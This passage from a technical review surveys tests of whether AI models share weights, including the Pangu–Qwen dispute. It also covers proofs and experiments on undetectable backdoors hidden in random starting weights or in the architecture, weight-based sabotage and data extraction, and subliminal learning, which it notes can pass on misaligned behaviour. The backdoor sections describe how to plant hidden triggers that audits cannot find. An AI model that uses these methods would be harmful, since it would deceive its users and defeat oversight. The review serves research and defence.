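For the Qwen model with the replaced table, n = 896 and c = 326, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The method is hard to defeat with noise. When Zhang added random noise as large as the embedding weights to another Qwen model, the overlap stayed at 99.8% of its maximum, while the model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 50% to 27%, close to the score expected from guessing.

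The formula assumes that the best rotation between unrelated models is uniformly random. Zhang proves this for a table of random numbers, but not for a trained table. Adam adjusts each entry separately, so training with it is symmetric under reordering but not, in general, under rotation. The matches are convincing, particularly because models with different seeds did not produce them, but a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ should not be taken literally.

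### Tests that use the order of the training data

All these methods except Wu and colleagues' output comparison need access to the suspect model's internals, which a company does not provide if it offers the model only through a chat service. For this situation, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different random choice, the order in which the original developer shuffled the training data.

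Language models retain more from recent training examples than from old ones. The developer therefore measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the original training data, and calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the texts' positions in the training order. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so subtracting an unrelated model's scores makes the test more sensitive. If the suspect model is independent of the original training run, its probabilities don't depend on the random order of the texts, so the expected correlation is zero. The p-value is exact for the same reason as in the test that shuffles hidden units.

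Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. They can also test a text, sometimes as short as a few hundred tokens, without access to the model that wrote it. They repeat the last part of the original model's training, such as the final 1%, with the data in different orders, and check whether the text is unusually probable under the original model compared with these reruns.

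The developer needs a record of the training order but does not have to plan for the test or alter the model. However, a match indicates a shared training order rather than a shared initialization. Pythia models of different sizes share no weights but saw their data in the same order, so this test should link them, while a test for shared initialization should not. Two models with the same random initialization but separately shuffled data would count as independent under this test.

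### The dispute over Pangu

On June 30, 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of many parallel sub-networks. According to the technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), it was pretrained on 13 trillion tokens. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the intrinsic-fingerprint paper, in which Yoon and colleagues accuse Huawei of deriving the model from Qwen2.5-14B, made by its competitor Alibaba. The alleged method was upcycling, in which a developer builds a larger model from a smaller one's weights and continues training.

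The main evidence is the similarity between the standard deviation curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. Their correlations for the four types of attention matrix ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, averaging 0.927, while most other pairs among twelve models had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. Models with a known common origin also had very similar curves, including one that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own smaller models. HonestAGI also cited a 2024 Qwen team copyright notice in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025).

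Huawei denied the accusation the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes Huawei's research lab saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The Decoder reports that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where HonestAGI had posted it.

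The copyright notice is evidence that Huawei used some of the Qwen team's code. This fits both accounts, because anyone can use another company's code to train a new model from a random start.

The correlation of 0.927 is more suspicious, but it does not establish that Pangu's weights came from Qwen. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the curves contain little independent information. Yoon and colleagues calculated the statistical significance of their correlations, but the usual test assumes a true correlation of zero, which is the wrong baseline when most pairs of models reach 0.3 to 0.7. Some correlations within the Qwen family were as high as 0.9, which may reflect shared methods as well as shared weights. The paper also has no control comparing two models trained with the same architecture and recipe but different seeds.

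The result justifies a more specific test. Huawei published the weights, so researchers can check whether individual units in Pangu pair up with units in Qwen2.5-14B, as they should after upcycling. A strong match would be very hard to explain by similar recipes. No match would favour Huawei, but less decisively, because 13 trillion tokens of further training is far more than in any case where Zhu and colleagues demonstrated their tests. Zhang lists Pangu Pro MoE among "models of unclear origin".

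### What a match proves

A match in the order or pairing of units is strong evidence that two models share weights somewhere in their history. Release dates and other records are needed to determine which came first, or whether both descend from a third model.

A match does not always mean that someone copied trained weights. Two teams that used the same public code, architecture and seed could start from identical random weights, and Zhang's same-seed models matched even though they had trained on different data. Such a coincidence is unlikely for large models from separate companies, and an investigator can rule it out by asking for the seeds.

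Many developers publish weights so that others can build on them, so copying a model does not always breach its licence. Meta's terms, for example, require products that use its models to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", as Kuditipudi and colleagues note. A match with Llama 3 would establish that a product used the model, and the product would breach this term if it did not display those words.

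Tests of weights mostly fail to detect distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own model R1. A test of weights would link these models to Qwen or Llama but not to R1, although the behaviour that made them valuable came from R1. Output comparisons are less precise. In Wu and colleagues' tests on five of these models, the true base was always among the top two of 33 candidates but ranked first only once. Data-order tests might detect some distillation, because the student learns from text written by a teacher that was itself affected by the order of its training data, but the signal would have to survive the student's training.

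### What an auditor would need from developers

A developer accused of copying has trouble proving that it didn't copy with the finished weights alone. It would have better evidence if, before training, it had published a cryptographic hash of its seed and initialization code, a short string that reveals neither but lets anyone verify them once disclosed. An auditor could then regenerate the starting weights and run the exact test between them and the finished model. The regenerated weights are untrained, independent random draws, so they meet both of the test's conditions, and the p-value would be exact whatever the developer did afterwards.

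No published result shows whether this test would still detect the random start after training on trillions of tokens. Early checkpoints would make it easier, because the auditor could link the random start to the first checkpoint and each checkpoint to the next. A dishonest developer might forge checkpoints by blending a copied model with random weights. The auditor could catch this by briefly retraining from one checkpoint on the recorded data and checking whether that leads to the next. The same records would make the data-order test possible. A developer who wants evidence that does not depend on records could instead hide a proof of ownership in the random weights before training.

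## Proofs and experiments on backdoors hidden in random starting weights

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that only someone with a secret key can trigger. Cryptographers have proved that whoever draws a network's random starting weights can hide a backdoor in them that no practical test will find, even with full access to the finished model. But the proofs cover only networks in which those random weights stay fixed during training. It is an open question whether such a backdoor would still work if training changed the weights that hold it.

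### Tampering with only the random numbers

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own records, but the company may have kept a way to turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* to ask what the bank could detect.

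Goldwasser and colleagues' strongest results concern random-feature models, which have one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and never change. Training adjusts only the output weights, which combine the hidden units' values into a decision. They prove that the company can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the draw of the random weights, while running exactly the agreed training procedure on the bank's own data. The company can then flip the model's decision by adding a small change, the key, to an input. Even if the bank inspects every weight, the training data and the random numbers, it has no practical way to tell that anything is wrong.

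In the main version, which uses cosine units, the altered weights have a regular pattern along one secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can easily see the pattern, but finding it without knowing the direction is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no program with a feasible running time can tell an altered model from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing, when each is equally likely. An exhaustive search might still find the backdoor, but it would take far too long.

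The guarantee depends on unproved assumptions that certain problems are computationally hard. For cosine units, these are lattice problems from the same family that underlies post-quantum cryptography. For a second version with ReLU units, the problem is finding a hidden cluster of connected points in a random graph. The ReLU guarantee is somewhat weaker. As Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, the auditor's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than cryptographers normally require.

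These results rule out certifying a model as safe using only efficient tests of its finished weights. Even if an honest training method always produced models that no small change to the input could fool, those tests could not distinguish them from a backdoored model, for which every input has a small change that fools it.

The backdoor also has practical weaknesses. The same key works on every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that, in the cosine version, people without the key can efficiently find more powerful misleading inputs than the key provides. This does not make the tampering detectable, but it means the key gives its owner less of an advantage than the original result suggests.

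### What the 2022 proofs establish about further training

The bank might train the delivered model a little more to try to disrupt a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail, but for a different construction, which adds a check for a digital signature alongside the ordinary network. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If the input contains a valid signature, the check overrides the network's output. An auditor who can only query the model will not find this backdoor, though one who reads the weights might.

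The check does nothing on inputs without a valid signature, and ordinary training data contain none. In most natural designs, its weights therefore receive no gradient, and further training does not change them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer and a few times as many units, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent never changes it. In the rebuilt network, a small change to any single weight has no effect on the output, so every gradient is zero. A client who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that training had no effect. The result also does not cover weight decay, which can change weights without a gradient.

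For backdoors in the random weights themselves, Goldwasser and colleagues leave survival under gradient descent as an open question.

### Deep networks with a frozen random layer

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extended the idea to deep networks in July 2026. Their backdoor's key is a large, fixed change that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. Most research on misleading inputs instead looks for tiny changes to the input that change the output a lot. In a system that compares images, for example, the backdoor could produce a false match. The key's owner can't choose the output, so this gives less control than being able to flip a decision at will.

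The proof has three conditions:

1. The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that compresses n input values into m numbers, and it stays frozen throughout training.
2. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest distance between the outputs of two different inputs that an efficient attacker can find without the key. The denominator is the largest distance between the outputs of an input and the partner that the key gives it. A strength above 1 means that every pair made with the key has closer outputs than any pair an efficient attacker can find without it.

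They prove that a trainer can alter the draw of the first layer so that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

total variation distance ≤ √(m/n), and strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. The total variation distance is the most that any test's probability of raising an alarm can differ between honest and altered models. If it is 0.03, a test that flags 5% of honest models flags at most 8% of altered ones. This holds however much computing power the auditor has, so the backdoor is statistically undetectable, a stronger property than computational undetectability. The bound on the distance is also close to the best possible, because an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about √(m/n).

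Suppose the first layer compresses a million input values into 1,000 numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance is about 0.03, and 2^(n/m) is 2^1000, or about 10^301. The later layers reduce the strength, but not by enough to matter. The proof allows only activation functions that never flatten completely, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero. With the usual multiplier of 0.01, ten layers of leaky ReLU would divide the guaranteed strength by 10^20.

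A counting argument explains the exponent. There are 2^n ways to move each of n input values up or down by 1. With an honestly sampled random matrix, the chance that one such change shifts all m outputs by less than a small fraction κ of the usual amount is roughly κ^m. The expected number of changes that do so is 2^n κ^m, which is about 1 when κ is 2^(−n/m). Honestly trained networks therefore also contain pairs of inputs with nearly the same outputs, but finding one is infeasible if the lattice problems are hard. The dishonest trainer already knows a pair but gets almost the same kind of network, which is why the tampering leaves so little statistical trace.

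### How far the demonstrations go

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small example with the Fashion-MNIST clothing images. A frozen random layer compressed each image's 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and the trained layers turned these into a vector meant to be similar for similar items. A simple classifier using the vectors was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. They then added a scaled-up version of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's vector was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was.

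The demonstration shows that a network meeting the three conditions can learn a simple task and that the key still works after the later layers have trained. It does not test the theorem's guarantee, which means little at this size because √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8, far less than the 448 that divides it. Bogdanov and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and leave the actual total variation distance for future work.

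They also tested a single random layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs. The key shifted the output by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without the key, the smallest shift that three other algorithms found was 0.03, nearly 200 million times as large. But this key is much stronger than the theorem can hide from an auditor with unlimited computing power. The researchers think it may still be undetectable in practice, but they have no proof.

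### A key as proof of who trained a model

An honest developer can use the same key to prove ownership of a model. Anyone can check the claim by running the model on an all-zero input and on the key, then seeing whether the outputs nearly match. Under the same hardness assumptions, nobody else could produce a key that passes. The check takes only two queries, whereas the weight-based tests for shared ancestry require access to the weights.

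Once the key is published, it no longer works as proof, because others can make the same claim. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that someone knows a secret without revealing it. The key identifies only whoever generated the random layer, so if one company supplied that frozen layer and another trained the rest of the network, the key would identify the first.

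### Why the guarantees need a layer that never trains

The frozen layer keeps its exact starting weights because it is never trained. Training it like the other layers could disrupt the key's effect, which depends on a very precise cancellation among the weights, but it would not make the tampering easier to detect. An auditor could run the same training on any set of starting weights, so if training revealed the difference between altered and unaltered weights, the auditor could already have detected the tampering from the starting weights.

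The test with 100 inputs allows a rough estimate of how fragile that cancellation is. A random change of +1 or −1 to every input would shift the output by about 3.2 in the same units. If training changed the matrix by 1% of its Frobenius norm, in a way unrelated to the key, the key would shift the output by about 1% of 3.2, or 0.03, which is no better than the best algorithm managed without the key. Lazy training could keep the change below 1%, but ordinary language-model training changes every layer, and even supervised fine-tuning moved the weights by about 15% in Shiromani's measurements. Neither set of proofs shows that a backdoor in a language model's random starting weights would work after training.

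In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the cosine version of the 2022 backdoor with standard numerical software, as they report in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. In a small model with 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, the key flipped 87% of predictions, and more than 99% after they tightened one setting. A random key flipped about 49%, which is chance level. The backdoored model's accuracy on normal inputs was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model.

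Six comparisons of weights and outputs found no significant difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models with each other and again found none. This checks for false alarms, not for sensitivity as they present it, because testing sensitivity requires a model with a known, detectable difference. They do not claim that the lattice problem is hard at such small sizes. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives further training, though they note that this would require only more experiments, not new theory.

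Other recent work plants the backdoor after training, so it is not evidence about what survives from a random start. Eggen and colleagues alter one layer of trained image classifiers, including a vision transformer, and conjecture that nobody can detect the change. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives a proof for pretrained classifiers, but the clean model in its comparison is a copy with random noise added to the weights. An auditor who had the original model could compare the backdoored model with that instead.

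### Starting weights that spoil training

Starting weights can be harmful without a key. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) rearranged a network's random starting weights so that most of its ReLU units output zero on typical inputs. This keeps the same numbers, so the mean, variance and histogram of each layer's weights do not change. A unit that always outputs zero receives no gradient, so training cannot repair it.

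On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from over 90% to slightly above 50% when only a few of the 49 units in one layer could respond. Twelve working units were enough for normal accuracy. In a milder version of the attack, which left more units with some chance of responding, most networks took longer to train but eventually reached normal accuracy. The damage therefore lasts only if it prevents training from changing the affected weights. The signature check survives training for a similar reason, because it receives no gradient.

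Such sabotage could be hard to diagnose because the loss curve looks ordinary. Grosse and colleagues reviewed 115 questions about failing networks on programming forums and found only four where the advice might have led someone to the cause.

Other malicious starting weights can cause harm without persisting through training. In federated learning, a central server sends a model to many users, who compute gradients on their own data and send them back. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021) describes starting weights that make many units each respond to only one example in a batch, so the returned gradients reveal those examples. The server could extract 45.7% of the images in a batch of 100, compared with 21.8% using ordinary random weights.

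### Backdoors in the architecture

A backdoor in the architecture, the code that defines the layers and their connections, can survive even a complete replacement of the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues modified an image classifier so that a small checkerboard in the corner of a picture disrupts a later layer. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 80.2% on normal pictures and 10.0%, no better than chance, on pictures with the checkerboard.

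They then discarded all the weights, drew new random ones and trained the network on pictures of faces. The checkerboard still reduced accuracy to chance. Two backdoors they had planted in the weights of other networks disappeared completely after the same treatment. An architectural backdoor therefore does not depend on starting weights persisting. It is also easier to find in principle, because it needs a direct path from the input to a later part of the network, which someone reading the code could notice. The attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the network will give, since that depends on weights that do not exist yet.

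### Defences

Checking whether the starting weights look random is a poor defence. Undetectable backdoors are designed to pass such checks, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) warn in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that simpler manipulations can also pass. They worry that a trainer could fake a training history by starting from "random" weights that are already close to the finished model.

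A better defence takes the choice of random numbers away from the trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply them, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Even requiring a short seed for a standard random number generator would help, because specially altered weights would almost certainly match no seed. The trainer could still try many seeds and keep a convenient one, so the seed should also be outside its control. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) proposes to do this by deriving the random numbers from a cryptographic hash that the trainer has committed to. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) instead uses a public seed that nobody can predict before the training task begins.

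Regenerating the weights takes care because the same seed can give different numbers on different hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that one common random-number function gave identical results on five types of graphics processor only when it generated at most 40,960 numbers at a time. The weights for larger layers had to be generated in several smaller draws.

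The auditor must also confirm that training began from the agreed weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a compact fingerprint of the model at every step and recomputes a random sample of steps. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The verifier receives the complete starting state and checks what follows from it, so the system still needs a separate guarantee that the starting weights were random.

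A client who controls the training can easily draw fresh starting weights, but doing so is much less useful to a client who has already received a finished model. Replacing a frozen random layer would probably ruin the model, as fresh random values did in the layer-reset experiments on simple networks. The client would then have to train again from scratch, which is the work it wanted to avoid, and even then an architectural backdoor would remain.

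Training every layer would probably weaken a backdoor that depends on precise cancellation, as the 1% estimate suggests. But this has not been proved, and the estimate assumes that the weight changes are unrelated to the key. Until someone tests it, full training is a weaker safeguard than controlling the random draw, which adds almost nothing to the cost of a training run.

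## Teacher and student experiments: traits that pass only between models with a common start

Starting weights can matter even if nobody has tampered with them, because models that share a start can pick up traits from each other's output. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model fine-tuned on number sequences from another model can acquire that model's preference for a particular animal, although the sequences contain no references to animals. They called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The effect is most reliable when teacher and student are built from the same model, such as GPT-4.1 in the example from Nature Asia's summary.

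In most of these experiments, the models start from the same pretrained weights. The direct test of a shared random start is a much smaller experiment, in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits without seeing any.

### How the number experiment works

The teacher is the model that writes the data, and the student is the model that trains on it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

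1. Give a language model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it that it loves cats. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers. Discard every reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune the original model on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the cat prompt. This is the student.
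4. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names cats.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model named the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers, and the student named it in 91.1%. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the cat prompt, named it in 2.9%, so training on numbers does not by itself create the preference.

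Skills can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy. After a student from the same base model trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, its letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points. A control student trained on the base model's answers to the same instructions did not improve. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour.

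### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small step of imitation cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the student trains on. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of the argument that linearizes around the starting weights.

Let both models start at w₀, and let a be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. J is the matrix of gradients of the model's outputs on some input x, taken at w₀. If a is small, the teacher's output on x is about f(x; w₀) + Ja. The student still outputs f(x; w₀), so the two differ by Ja. If the student's loss is half the squared difference, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes its weights by

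b = ηJᵀJa.

The inner product of the two changes is then

a · b = η aᵀJᵀJa = η‖Ja‖² ≥ 0.

It is a quadratic form that cannot be negative, because it equals a squared length times a positive number.

The same calculation explains how a trait can pass from teacher to student. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step on some loss L, such as its error in recognising digits, then a = −ε∇L, and the student's step changes L by about ∇L · b = −(η/ε)‖Ja‖². This quantity is never positive, so the student's error on the teacher's task falls or stays the same, even if x has nothing to do with that task.

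In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) showed transfer on seven new kinds of task. They also conclude from the theorem that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry the trait. The theorem does not imply this, because the inner product is zero if the change to the teacher does not affect the teacher's output on x.

Zhang and Chen trained small networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then trained a teacher further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the teacher's weights from before the swap and imitated only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student confused trousers and sandals about 41% as often as the teacher, with a standard error of 16 points. In convolutional networks, almost none of the confusion passed to the student.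 So even with a shared start, a trait passes only if the outputs that the student imitates reflect the change in the teacher.

### Where the proof needs the shared start

Now suppose the student starts from a different random draw, w₀′, with gradients J′. Its first step is

b = ηJ′ᵀ[f(x; w₀) − f(x; w₀′) + Ja],

and the inner product with the teacher's change becomes

a · b = η(J′a) · [f(x; w₀) − f(x; w₀′)] + η(J′a) · (Ja).

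The first term depends on the difference between two untrained networks, which is unrelated to what the teacher learned. The second multiplies the effects of the same weight change on two different networks, and these effects can point in the same or opposite directions. Neither term is a square, so the sum can have either sign. Transfer is still possible, but the theorem no longer predicts it.

The two models need to share the relationship between changes in weights and changes in behaviour, but their hidden units don't need to be in the same order. If the student started from w₀ with its hidden units reordered, each of its steps would be a reordered version of the original step and would change its behaviour in the same way, even though the raw inner product could be close to zero.

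### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers a single small step by the student towards a teacher that has not moved far from the start. After that step, the student computes its gradients at new weights, so the product is no longer an exact square. Zhang and Chen varied the teacher's learning rate in a version of the digit experiment. As the teacher moved farther from the start, the student's accuracy first rose, because there was more to imitate, and then fell.

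Language-model experiments also differ from the theorem's setting because the student trains on text instead of the teacher's full output probabilities. Text sampled from those probabilities gives the same gradient on average, with added noise. Filtering removes some replies, which changes that average, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem doesn't explain transfer in the usual experiment either, because the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt. A prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so a is exactly zero. Cloud and colleagues also found transfer from teachers that had acquired a trait by fine-tuning, which the theorem does cover, but much of the later work uses prompts.

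### Learning digits from noise

In the digit experiment, the network has ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled pictures from MNIST, using only its digit outputs. The student then trains to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Its training data includes no pictures of digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs.

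Li and colleagues did this with a network that had one hidden layer. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10%.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same random start as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different random start | 9.52% |
| Same start, no imitation training | 8.37% |
| Same start, only the auxiliary output layer trained | 8.37% |
| Same start, only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |

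The last two rows show that the ability passes through the hidden layer. Imitation gives the student's digit outputs no gradient, so they keep their random starting weights. They are still useful because the teacher's digit outputs started with the same weights, and the teacher's hidden layer learned features that suit them. When the student's hidden layer becomes similar to the teacher's, the student's untrained digit outputs can use those features too.

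The student with a separate start also has untrained digit outputs, and they are unrelated to the teacher's, so it would score about 10% even if its hidden layer had learned something useful. The experiment therefore shows only that the ability to name digits does not pass between separate random starts. Useful features might still pass, and fitting a new output layer to labelled digits would test this.

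Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the shared-start experiment with 100 seeds and three auxiliary outputs. The students' accuracy averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26% to 76%. Every run was well above chance, so the effect does not depend on a lucky random draw.

Kitkana and Arora also looked beyond the first step, comparing the gradient for imitating the teacher with the gradient for recognising digits at each step. The two had a positive inner product on 78% of steps, although their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When they removed the part of each imitation step that would have helped with digits, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This shows that many tiny improvements add up to the final ability, but it does not confirm the theorem's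 explanation for them, because the intervention would block such improvements whatever their cause.

### What the common start contributes

The teacher learned to recognise digits from labelled pictures. The random start did not contain this ability, since the student scored below 10% without imitation training. Because both networks had the same start, a given change to the weights had a similar effect in each. Learning to imitate the teacher's meaningless outputs therefore changed the student's weights in ways that also helped it recognise digits.

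The student begins imitating the teacher from the random start they share, so its success is evidence that training had not erased the teacher's relationship to that start. Similarly, in the layer-reset experiments, the other layers of a trained network still depended on one layer's particular random values. Both results show that training builds on features of the random draw, but not that one draw favours a particular ability or preference.

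The teacher in Kitkana and Arora's experiment trained for only about 250 steps, while the Pythia models trained for 143,000. The digit results are therefore weak evidence that a fully pretrained language model still shares a coordinate system with its random initialization. In the usual language-model tests, teacher and student start from the same pretrained weights, so their common coordinate system could come from the original random draw, pretraining or both.

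### How a preference passes through numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism for teachers with a system prompt. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the values it passes between layers, to shift its behaviour. Blank and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. They then tested this vector in three ways:

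- Data from a teacher that had the vector added, but no cat prompt, still passed on the preference.
- Removing the vector from a prompted teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer.
- Fine-tuning on the numbers gave the student a similar vector of its own, and undoing the change along this vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

This may also mean that the theorem applies to prompted teachers after all. Adding a fixed vector at every position has the same effect as changing a layer's biases, so the prompt acts approximately like a small change to the weights.

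The mechanism helps explain why only some traits pass. Adding the vector for frogs, giraffes, rabbits or raccoons to the original model did not make it favour that animal, and none of these preferences passed to the student. But the vector does not account for the whole effect. Blank and colleagues found that plain SGD fitted the numbers about as well as Adam in language models without passing on the preference, whereas Cloud and colleagues had found that a single SGD step was enough to pass on a trait in the small networks of the digit experiment. Traits may therefore pass by different mechanisms in the two experiments.

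*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a broader explanation, in which the teacher turns a preference into a pattern of numbers much as a random network would. Because the pattern is arbitrary, a student can recover the preference only if it shares the structure that produced the pattern. This fits the finding that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

### A fragile effect in language models

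Most of these language-model experiments use LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small, low-rank addition to each matrix. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in Qwen, Llama or OLMo models when they trained all the weights.

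The preference also depends on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student trained with Qwen's default system prompt and named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers. Without that prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That may be true of number sequences and animal preferences, but the digit experiment does not use LoRA.

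A student can also fail to acquire a trait that is present in its training data. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that best explained a set of number sequences, and in 18 of 20 runs the recovered prompt named the teacher's favourite animal. The search also worked on some data that had not changed the student's preference. When they changed the training method, for example by training only the embedding table, transfer appeared in some models that had shown none. A student's lack of a trait is therefore weak evidence that the trait was absent from its training data.

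### Related traits and images

The student does not always acquire the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for certain cities, animals and colours, and measured how much training a student on their output raised the probability of every other answer in the same category. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For instance, a teacher's preference for emerald could raise the probability of green more than the probability of emerald. In 56.4% of cases, an answer from the same group, such as a similar colour, gained more.

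*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that students sometimes picked up the subject of a teacher's attitude but not whether the teacher loved or hated it. Students named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers when their teacher loved cats and in 39% when it hated them, compared with 8% for the original model. For some other traits, the attitude did pass to the students. They named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers when their teacher loved it, but in only 3% when it hated it.

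Amjith and colleagues also found that training a text-and-image model on numbers changed how it represents pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the representations of unrelated pictures shifted towards the teacher's trait. They also used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a cat student, the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Colour and art-style students had effects of less than one percentage point.

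These results fit the idea of a shared coordinate system better than that of a specific message hidden in the numbers. The numbers push the student in the same direction that the prompt pushed the teacher. This direction also affects related words and even pictures, because the same weights handle them all.

### Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required a shared base model, and several later results are consistent with this. In *Beyond Owls*, a student based on Nemotron, a different model from the teacher's, counted letters with 9.5% accuracy, versus 9.3% for its control. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from Qwen helped predict numbers from a Qwen teacher, while the corresponding vectors from OLMo made those numbers harder to predict.

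But a shared base model is not always necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher prompted to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap. The paper also reviews work in which traits pass between model families more readily through ordinary language than through numbers. Ordinary language can carry associations that any competent model would recognise, so this transfer may not need a common coordinate system.

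*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested the role of the random start in language models more directly, by varying what teacher and student shared during pretraining. Transfer did not require the same random start, data order, training text, model size or architecture. Its strength could also change when the two models swapped roles. A common start is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain this difference, which must depend partly on what each model learned or how readily it learns.

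For language models, then, a common start makes transfer much easier, at least through number sequences, but does not determine whether it happens. The passing of a trait from one model to another is therefore not enough to show that they share an ancestor. The strength of the transfer also has to be compared with that between models known to be unrelated. Using a student with a different base model should reduce the risk of passing on an unwanted trait, but does not eliminate it.

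## Fine-tuning experiments: does later training remove earlier dispositions?

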